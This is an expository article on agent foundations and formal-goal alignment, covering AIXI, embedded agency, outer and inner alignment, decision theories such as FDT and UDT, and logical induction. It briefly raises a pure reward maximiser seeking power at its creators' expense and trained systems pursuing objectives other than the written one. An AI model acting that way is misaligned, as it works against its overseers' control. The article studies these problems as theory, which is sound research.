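# Mathematical theories of agency and complete formal goals for AI

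## Two research aims: understanding agents and writing down a goal

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how idealised agents should reason, make decisions and change themselves. Formal-goal alignment is a plan to write down, entirely in mathematics, a goal that would be safe no matter how capable the AI pursuing it became, and then to build that AI. Both are part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want, and both are concerned with future systems more capable than any person.

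Soares and Fallenstein (2014) treated these aims as separate questions in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. They asked how to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, and how to specify beneficial goals formally. They also asked how to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from its programmers, who will certainly make mistakes.

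They use chess as a comparison. A chess program needs a definition of checkmate, which is the goal, and an account of how to reach it. Claude Shannon gave that account in 1950, as a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but the idea of it explains why practical shortcuts work. The rules of chess define the goal in a line or two, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the search. For an AI acting in the world, researchers have a good draft of the search but only proposals for the goal.

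### A small decision

An agent is a system that we can usefully describe as choosing actions for their results. For example, a greenhouse controller might have to decide at dusk whether to run the heater. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that the agent can prefer outcomes with higher numbers. The controller's utility function might assign 10 to live seedlings and a full fuel tank, 8 to live seedlings and an empty tank, and 0 to dead seedlings. The controller also needs a prior, which is the set of weights it gives to its hypotheses before it has any evidence, such as 0.3 for frost and 0.7 for a mild night.

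| Action | Frost (0.3) | Mild night (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Heater off | 0 | 10 | 7 |

The last column shows the expected utility of each action, which is the sum of its utilities multiplied by the weights of their hypotheses. An agent that maximises expected utility runs the heater. A forecasting service then predicts a mild night, as it does before 80% of mild nights and 20% of frosty ones. By Bayes' rule, the weight on frost falls from 0.3 to about 0.1. Leaving the heater off now has an expected utility of about 9, so the agent leaves it off and saves fuel.

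The table also assumes that the controller describes the world in terms of seedlings, fuel and frost. These make up its ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. A controller that represents the world only as a column of voltages has no entry for "seedling", so someone would have to work out which voltages correspond to a live seedling before the 10 meant anything.

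### AIXI in one line

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this recipe to an agent that knows nothing in advance about its world. He named the agent AIXI. Google DeepMind's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a textbook on the theory, presents it as the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote its simplest version in one line, which in slightly more compact notation reads:

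$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big[ \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The pair $x_k$ consists of the observation and the reward. The agent runs for $m$ cycles, so $a_{1:m}$ is the list of all its actions and $x_{1:m}$ is the list of all its observations and rewards.

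The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a computer program that represents one hypothesis about how the world works. $U$ is a universal machine, which can run any program, so $U(q, a_{1:m})$ is the stream of observations and rewards that $q$ produces when given the agent's actions as input. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the stream being considered. That stream includes everything the agent has already seen, so AIXI learns by permanently eliminating programs that don't match its past observations and rewards. The formula also covers noisy worlds, because a noisy world is a mixture of deterministic ones.

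The term $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the prior, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler worlds get more weight. Suppose only two programs still fit the controller's records, one that produces a mild night and one that produces frost. If the mild program is one bit shorter, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and heating has the higher expected value, 8 versus 6.7. If it is three bits shorter, the weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and leaving the heater off has the higher expected value, 8.9 versus 8.

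The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the last. The alternating sums and maxima to its left represent the agent's planning. Each $\sum$ averages over what the environment might return, and each $\max$ selects the agent's best action given what it will have seen by that point. A chess program alternates similarly between its own best move and its opponent's, but AIXI uses an average in place of the opponent's best move. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action instead of its score.

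*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains the sense in which AIXI is optimal. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable worlds with the simplicity weights, though other agents can collect more reward in particular worlds. AIXI also needs no separate rule for exploration. It explores because reducing uncertainty raises its expected reward later on, and it stops once it has learned enough.

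AIXI is uncomputable, meaning no computer can run it, so practical versions only approximate it. Hutter described one that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Fourteen years later, Genewein and colleagues still considered algorithms that scale up from the theory elusive. They compared the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide plans for an engine.

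### The goal as an input

The formula does not specify what the rewards are for. According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI starts without the reward function and has to infer it from the signals the environment sends, as it infers everything else. A designer could tie the reward to live seedlings or to digits of π without changing anything else in the formula. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this point, holding that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

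In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$ over the whole history of actions and percepts (what the agent receives in each cycle). They proved that a best policy exists whenever $u$ is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of the history nearly determines its value. They were partly motivated by safety, since a pure reward maximiser would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. For alignment, one might prefer a utility function that is "modular and user-specifiable".

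If the reward sum is replaced with another utility function $u$, then $u$ may need a value for histories that break off, which the reward sum provided implicitly. Such histories arise because some programs in the prior stop producing output partway through, which can be read as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The safe action pays 1 per cycle, and the risky one pays 2 but ends the history with probability 1/2 each time. If the weight on reward is 1/2 in the first cycle and halves with every cycle after that, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

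But if we subtract 3 from every reward, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent now prefers the action that tends to kill it. The ordinary sum scores everything after death as 0, and that 0 was already part of the goal, whether or not the designer thought about it.

Even this wider $u$ depends only on what the agent has done and perceived. A goal about the seedlings themselves also requires a way to get from percepts to things in the world.

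### The agent's place in the world

The other gap in the formula concerns the agent, whose actions enter $U$ from outside. AIXI never considers that the program running the world might also be running AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist and liken it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating the player. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI's hypotheses are all computable worlds and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no world it can consider contains it or a second AIXI.

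A real AI runs on hardware inside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents of this kind embedded, and list four features that set them apart from dualistic agents such as AIXI. Embedded agents:

- do not have well-defined input and output channels;
- are smaller than their environment;
- can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

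The greenhouse controller has, or could have, all of these. Its circuits warm the air it measures, so its actions and observations are not fully separate. It cannot store one complete description of the world, let alone every possible one. A more capable version might rewrite its own code, whereas AIXI always follows the same formula. Frost can crack the controller's circuit board just as it can crack the greenhouse glass.

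Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the items on the list as separate. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, and an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, in which case the agent doesn't have a single output channel.

Much of the research on agency tries to repair the formula on these points, but the obvious repair can fail. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions and its percepts as a single sequence. They proved that in a world where every percept copies the action before it, there are some sequences of actions for which joint AIXI's model never reliably learns the copying rule. Rescaling the model's predictions to add up to 1 at each step fixes this for deterministic worlds. However, an imagined adversary chooses the problematic sequences, and it is not known whether joint AIXI's own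 choices would ever produce one.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. These agents predict their own future actions along with everything else. The paper also widens the class of hypotheses beyond the computable so that it can include other agents of the same kind.

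Neither repair changes where the goal comes from. Joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues both maximise a reward supplied from outside. Even a perfect theory of embedded agency could in principle leave the goal unspecified.

### Outer and inner alignment

Research on formal goals is about which goal to give an AI. Formal-goal alignment means writing a goal that leads to good outcomes when something pursues it, and building an AI that does pursue it. The goal must lead to good outcomes even when the thing pursuing it is an ideal maximiser with unlimited computing power, and it must leave no words for the AI to interpret. QACI, the candidate that proponents of this approach have developed furthest, defines the goal in terms of what a person would answer after a long process of reflection.

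These parts correspond to what machine learning researchers call outer and inner alignment. *Inner and Outer Alignment*, an online survey, credits the framing to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A developer writes a loss function, which scores the system's errors, and training adjusts the system until the score is low. Outer alignment is the question of whether that written objective captures what people want. Inner alignment is the question of whether the trained system pursues the written objective or a different one that happened to do well in training. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Abram Demski traces the inner problem to the lack of any formal connection between the written objective and the one the system pursues, which means nobody can guarantee much about the system's aims.

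Alex Turner, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), criticised the usual strategy, which he set out as three steps. As summarised in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023), developers capture what they want in a loss function, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that objective.

In formal-goal alignment, writing the goal corresponds closely, but not exactly, to the outer problem, and building an AI that pursues it corresponds to the inner one. A loss function shapes a system during training, but what the system ends up pursuing has to be determined separately. Formal-goal alignment instead calls for an AI that takes the mathematical expression itself as input and acts to maximise it. AIXI would do much the same with Wyeth and Hutter's $u$, but this AI has to run on real hardware.

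### Two senses of "agent foundations"

The name "agent foundations" comes from MIRI, which explained in a 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) that it was retitling the agenda to distinguish it from another it would pursue in parallel. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since said that the term covers work on highly reliable agent design and on the puzzles of embedded agency. Highly reliable agent design consists of decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, learning by an agent inside its world, and trust between an agent and its smarter successors. The puzzles of embedded agency are mostly the same problems, plus conflict among an agent's own parts. Bensinger thought "agency foundations" might have been a better name, since the aim is to understand how agency works and few people would want the first very capable systems to be agents in every sense.

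Tamsin Leake, writing in 2023 for Orthogonal, a newly announced research organisation, uses the term differently. Leake treats agent foundations and formal-goal alignment as the single activity of building a coherent target "fully made of math" and finding a way to make an AI maximise it. The two usages overlap because MIRI's agenda included value learning among its six topics from the beginning, and value learning is a way of supplying a goal. They differ on results such as the one on joint AIXI, which is clearly agent foundations in Bensinger's sense but contributes nothing to the content of a target. Below, "agent foundations" has Bensinger's sense, and "formal-goal alignment" refers to Leake's project.

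## How an agent inside its world should choose

AIXI compares actions by feeding each one into $U$ and reading the output. An embedded agent cannot do this, because its choice is the output of a program that runs inside the world, and a fixed program with fixed inputs has only one output. To compare two actions, the agent has to work out what would happen if its program returned something it does not return. A statement about what would have happened if some fact had been different is a counterfactual, and it is a logical counterfactual if that fact is mathematical, such as the output of a program.

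Suppose the greenhouse controller has analyzed its own code and concluded that it will run the heater tonight. It must now estimate how the seedlings would do with the heater off. The usual method is conditional probability, which divides the probability of "heater off and seedlings alive" by the probability of "heater off". Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined. The problem remains even if the controller doesn't analyze its code, because standard probability theory assigns every logical truth a probability of 1, and the output of a known program is a logical truth.

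### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go for an agent that cares only about money and must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent, $A$, and its world, $U$, are short programs that can refer to each other's source code. $U$ returns 10 if $A$ returns 10, and 5 if $A$ returns 5.

$A$ spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if $A$ returns 5 then $U$ returns $x$, and if $A$ returns 10 then $U$ returns $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. If the search is long enough, $A$ always returns 5, even though the design looks sensible and one would expect it to return 10.

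The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. In plain words, if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true", then it can prove $P$. With $\Box P$ standing for "$P$ is provable", the theorem is:

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

So a system can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only when it can prove the statement anyway. Now let $P$ be "if $A$ returns 5 then $U$ returns 5, and if $A$ returns 10 then $U$ returns 0", and reason as follows:

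1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$.
2. $A$ finds it during its search. Since 5 is greater than 0, $A$ returns 5.
3. $U$ therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
4. $A$ does not return 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then", so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
5. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.

These steps use only the source code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can carry them out. The system has proved "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$. The agent finds that proof and takes the 5.

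The agent has made no logical mistake. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the 10, and it doesn't take the 10 because it has proved that sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More time to think does not help, because the agent finds the proof through a long search.

They admit the example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what each action yields and take whichever action comes out better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the genuine proof is very short in such a simple world. But spurious proofs are also short, and they barely get longer when the world gets harder to predict. In a complicated world, the agent may well find a spurious proof first.

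A real agent can't be certain of its own behaviour, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty makes the conditional probabilities well defined, but they can still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to be a disaster because it would be broken whenever it did so, and so it keeps going left.

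Another option is to make the agent try every action now and then, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. This often works, but it measures what an action does when nobody expects it. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might excuse one random theft as a freak event, but would reject the agent if it had a settled policy of stealing. An agent that learned about theft from its random thefts would therefore overestimate the value of stealing.

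### Newcomb's problem

The interviewer affects the outcome by predicting the agent. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, reduces this situation to its essentials. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a MIRI paper, gives the following version. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has since left, and the agent may take either box B alone or both boxes.

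| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential reasoning treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction. Given that the agent takes one box, box B is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Given that it takes both, box B is full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The agent therefore takes one box, which has the higher expected payoff.

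Causal reasoning starts from the fact that the agent's choice cannot change what is in box B. Let $p$ be the probability that box B is full. Taking only box B is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ dollars, and taking both boxes is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$ dollars. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of $p$, so the agent takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left box B empty, so 99 times in 100 the agent leaves with $1,000.

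A much less accurate predictor is enough. With these prizes, the two evidential values are equal when she is right 50.05% of the time, so any higher accuracy favours taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such problems to be common for AI systems, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Programmers who act on forecasts of what their system will do are already in the predictor's position.

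### What each theory holds fixed

Under the main decision theories, an agent should maximise expected utility. The theories differ in how the agent should construct the imagined world in which it takes a given action, particularly in what it should keep the same when it imagines taking a different one.

| Theory | What varies with the option | What the agent holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential (EDT) | The action and everything correlated with it | Only what it has observed |
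| Causal (CDT) | The physical action and its effects | Everything the action doesn't cause, including past predictions |
| Functional (FDT) | The output of its decision function and whatever depends on that output | Everything else, including facts that are merely correlated with the action |
| Updateless (UDT) | Its whole policy for responding to observations | The prior it had before it observed anything |

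Write $V$ for the utility of the outcome, $x$ for what the agent has observed and $a$ for an action. In slightly simplified notation, Yudkowsky and Soares define the first three theories as choosing the $a$ that maximises:

$$\text{EDT: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid a, x] \qquad \text{CDT: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(a), x] \qquad \text{FDT: } \mathbb{E}[V \mid do(F(x) = a)]$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the $do$ operator, which sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates only the variables that causally depend on it. In the causal formula, the variable being set is the agent's physical act, while in the functional formula it is the output of $F$, the function the agent computes when it decides.

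Evidential agents are vulnerable to an unusual kind of extortion. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A letter then arrives from an honest and perfect predictor, who sends it only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay the predictor $1,000, or there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. Given the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But paying doesn't change whether the house has termites, and anyone who can write such letters can keep taking money from the agent.

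Causal agents have trouble with predictors. In another of the paper's examples, Death has perfectly predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will be waiting there. The agent can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo. A causal agent imagines changing its own location while Death's stays the same, so it always wants to be in whichever city it doesn't expect to choose. If someone offers it, for $1, a truly random coin that would give it a real 50% chance of escape, it refuses because it believes it already has at least that chance.

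Functional decision theory is meant to keep the right correlations and drop the others. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's output. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both outputs as depending on the same function. They likewise treat an accurate prediction of an agent as a second calculation of the function that the agent computes. In Newcomb's problem, a functional agent therefore imagines the prediction changing along with its choice, calculates expected payoffs of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, and takes one box. It refuses to pay for the termite letter, because termites do not depend on anyone's decision function. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), evidential agents alter the imagined world most, causal agents alter it least, and functional agents fall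 in between.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case that isolates the updateless idea. A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

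An agent that updates on the coin toss compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses to pay. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. According to the entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on the online forum LessWrong, causal and evidential agents refuse when Omega asks, though they would have agreed beforehand to pay. Such an agent therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before it meets Omega, so that it will pay.

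Wei Dai proposed the updateless alternative a few months later. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the later form of it compactly. Before looking at its input, the agent considers every possible mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs and finds the best one:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f \sum_E M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

Here $E$ is a possible history of the world, $U(E)$ is its utility, and $M(f, E)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $E$ if it adopts $f$. When an input $X$ arrives, the agent returns $f^*(X)$. In Nesov's case the best mapping includes "if asked, pay", so the agent pays even though it knows the coin has landed tails.

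An agent following Yudkowsky and Soares's version of functional decision theory also pays. The formula does not condition on the observation $x$, and uses it only to determine which output of $F$ the agent considers changing. A functional agent that first updated its beliefs on the coin would refuse, because Omega would be asking for money in every world the agent still thought possible.

Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent game with no Omega in it. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob will say $p = 1/2$ and she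 will lose 25 cents every time. So to keep Bob from knowing when her card is high, she has to hide low cards too, even though showing one would save her 25 cents.

How well the updateless policy does depends on the agent's prior. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the prior gives No-mega a probability of $q$ and Omega the rest, paying Omega is the better policy only when the expected gain from Omega, $4{,}950(1-q)$, is more than the expected loss from No-mega, $10{,}000q$. This requires $q$ to be below about a third. Demski and Garrabrant raise the deeper difficulty that the method requires the earlier self to foresee every situation, but an agent smaller than its world will keep thinking of possibilities that its earlier self never considered.

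### Objections to functional decision theory

Evaluating the $do$ in the functional formula requires a map of what depends on the output of $F$, and nobody knows how to draw that map in general. Yudkowsky and Soares name this as the theory's main drawback. Pearl showed how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for logical dependence, so Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has the map.

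The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If a functional agent supposed in this way that its function had a different output, it could conclude that box B is full, that it is empty and that it contains a round square. The five-and-ten problem is much the same, because there a false condition made any payoff provable. Schwarz suggests that the agent instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is an ordinary possibility.

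Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible, and an agent needs to reason about only a narrow class of such suppositions, those about how other things would differ if its own function were different. This makes it reasonable to hope for a theory but doesn't provide one. Logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, addresses part of the problem.

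William MacAskill, another philosopher, doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. In MacAskill (2019), *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and the reverse. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what people there take the sign to mean. If so, whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and so is the number of boxes functional decision theory tells the agent to take. He adds that a predictor might not model the agent, but might only have noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. That looks like mere correlation, so an agent following the theory would take both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

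The other dispute is about verdicts. In MacAskill's best-known case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. A functional agent takes the left box, although it can see the bomb. MacAskill holds that any acceptable theory must require an agent that knows exactly what each option will bring to take the better one.

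Demski replied that the case should be judged as it stood before the prediction. An agent with a policy of taking the left box pays nothing and burns once in a trillion trillion cases, while an agent with the opposite policy always pays $100. By that standard the left box is better unless the agent values its life at more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. Dai was more conciliatory, replying that if the predictor simulated the agent seeing a bomb, an agent who sees one cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about "me", whichever of the two that is, has good reason to take the right box. Updateless decision theory can't express that kind of selfishness because its utility function ranges over whole histories of the world. Dai counts this as a problem for a theory of human choice, but sees no reason to build an AI with such values.

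Schwarz calls it "insane" to refuse to pay a blackmailer $1 to keep quiet about something ruinous when the threat has already arrived and will never recur. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results. They claim that functional agents do at least as well as others in every "fair" problem, where outcomes depend on what agents do and not on which theory they follow, but they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz points out that causal agents do better once a threat has arrived, and that functional agents do better only if we also count the threats they never receive.

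Philosophers have not entirely dismissed the theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests treating the disputed choices as cooperation with one's past self.

For someone designing an AI, the two sides are closer than this suggests. MacAskill accepts that the best disposition to have may lead to acts he considers irrational, such as cooperating with a copy of oneself, and the designer is the one who chooses the AI's disposition. But he expects the best procedure to program into an AI to be far messier than any of these theories, and to depend on the world the AI will face and its computing power.

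### The same goal under a threat

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that publishes a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She perfectly predicts what the victim will do, and starts the program only if the victim will pay.

Two agents, one causal and one functional, have the same utility function, which is the amount of money they end up with. When the causal agent receives the threat, it compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, so the agent loses $1,000. The functional agent compares a world in which its function returns "pay" with one in which it returns "refuse". The threat never comes in the second world, so the functional agent would refuse, and it loses nothing.

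The functional agent refuses blackmail only when refusing costs less on average than paying. If the blackmailer threatens refusers by mistake 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, and the agent refuses. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, and the agent pays.

A complete formal goal supplies a utility function $U$ but not a decision rule. The instruction to maximise $U$ has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the agent should evaluate the actions it does not take. A proof that a goal is safe would therefore have to state the decision rule, since a goal that is safe with one rule might leave an AI open to extortion with another.

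Designers could try to get the same behavior by changing the agent's goal. Schwarz would build a causal agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in, which would deter blackmailers just as well. But the agent would then value pride for its own sake, and will accept real losses to preserve it even when refusing deters nobody.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai specified the agent's goal and decision rule together. The agent has a utility function over the execution histories of programs, one of which may be our universe, and it chooses its output by working out how those programs would run. Dai left open how to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs. Some formal goals also contain their own counterfactuals. QACI, for example, depends on what a person would have answered if a stored text had been different.

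## How an agent should reason about a world larger than itself

AIXI and Dai's updateless agent both start with a list meant to cover every way the world could be, and neither can discover that the true world is missing from it. Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the reasoner can represent and has a weight above zero.

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why an embedded agent can't rely on this assumption. First, the agent is part of the world, so a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. Second, the model is also part of the world, so making it can change what it describes. They give the example of someone trying to map the final route of a road while the builders read each map and then build the road somewhere else, which makes every possible map wrong.

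Even without realizability, a Bayesian reasoner's prediction error is bounded relative to that of each of its hypotheses. Suppose the reasoner gives hypothesis $h$ a prior weight of $\pi(h)$. The probability it assigns to any series of observations is a weighted average over its hypotheses, so it is at least $\pi(h)$ times the probability under $h$. If we measure error in bits, the reasoner's total error exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log_2(1/\pi(h))$. For a weight of 1/8, that is 3 bits, however long the series is. So AIXI's total error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the predictor, even if the world isn't computable. But the known results about how well AIXI acts assume realizability.

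Most other guarantees fail when the truth is not among the hypotheses an agent considers. For example, the greenhouse controller might consider only two hypotheses, that frost comes on 20% of nights and that it comes on 80%, when in fact it comes at random on half of them. Each frosty night multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each mild night divides them by 4, so the odds never settle. If the controller starts with even odds, it is more than 99.9% sure of the 80% hypothesis whenever frosty nights lead by at least five. At other times, mild nights lead by that much and it is just as sure of the 20% hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, a reasoner's probabilities may not match observed frequencies, and it may badly misjudge averages and hidden causes.

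### Uncertainty about mathematics

An agent could know the laws of physics and the starting conditions and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a computer that may be working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program can work out the answer without new observations. But standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a perfect Bayesian must already be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

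Demski and Garrabrant explain why it doesn't work to compromise by starting with inconsistent probabilities and updating on each theorem as someone proves it. No computable distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic, so the starting prior contains no correct hypothesis. The probabilities then swing about as they did in the frost example.

Logical induction replaces consistency with a weaker requirement, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe in terms of a stock market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The market has three components:

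- A deductive process publishes theorems. The finite set $D_n$ contains everything it has published by day $n$.
- The reasoner sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for each sentence $\phi$ on each day $n$.
- A trader is a program that issues orders each day based on the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$.

To value a trader's holdings, we consider every assignment of true and false to the sentences that basic logic allows, given $D_n$. Each such assignment $W$ gives the holdings a value. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values over time,

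$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\},$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit, where $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$. In other words, the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader could have lost at most $4.50 before then, but from that day on it gains 50 cents a day forever. The criterion forbids such prices. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is provable but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is, ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is proved.

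Self-reference could make it impossible to set a price that traders can't exploit. Suppose a sentence says, in effect, "my price in this market is below 50 cents". Traders profit by buying it if its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and by selling it otherwise, because it is then false. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did neither. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do nothing at some price in between.

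They use this to construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the efficient traders, scales down each one's trades to fit a budget, and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to traders further down the list. On day $n$, it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, no matter which sentences turn out to be true. These gains add up to at most one dollar over all time, so the combined trader never exploits the market. If any individual trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can.

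Many properties follow from the criterion. Every price converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the market learns to price them near one dollar as quickly as the program lists them, even if their proofs take far longer to find. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor also learns to trust its own future probabilities more than its present ones.

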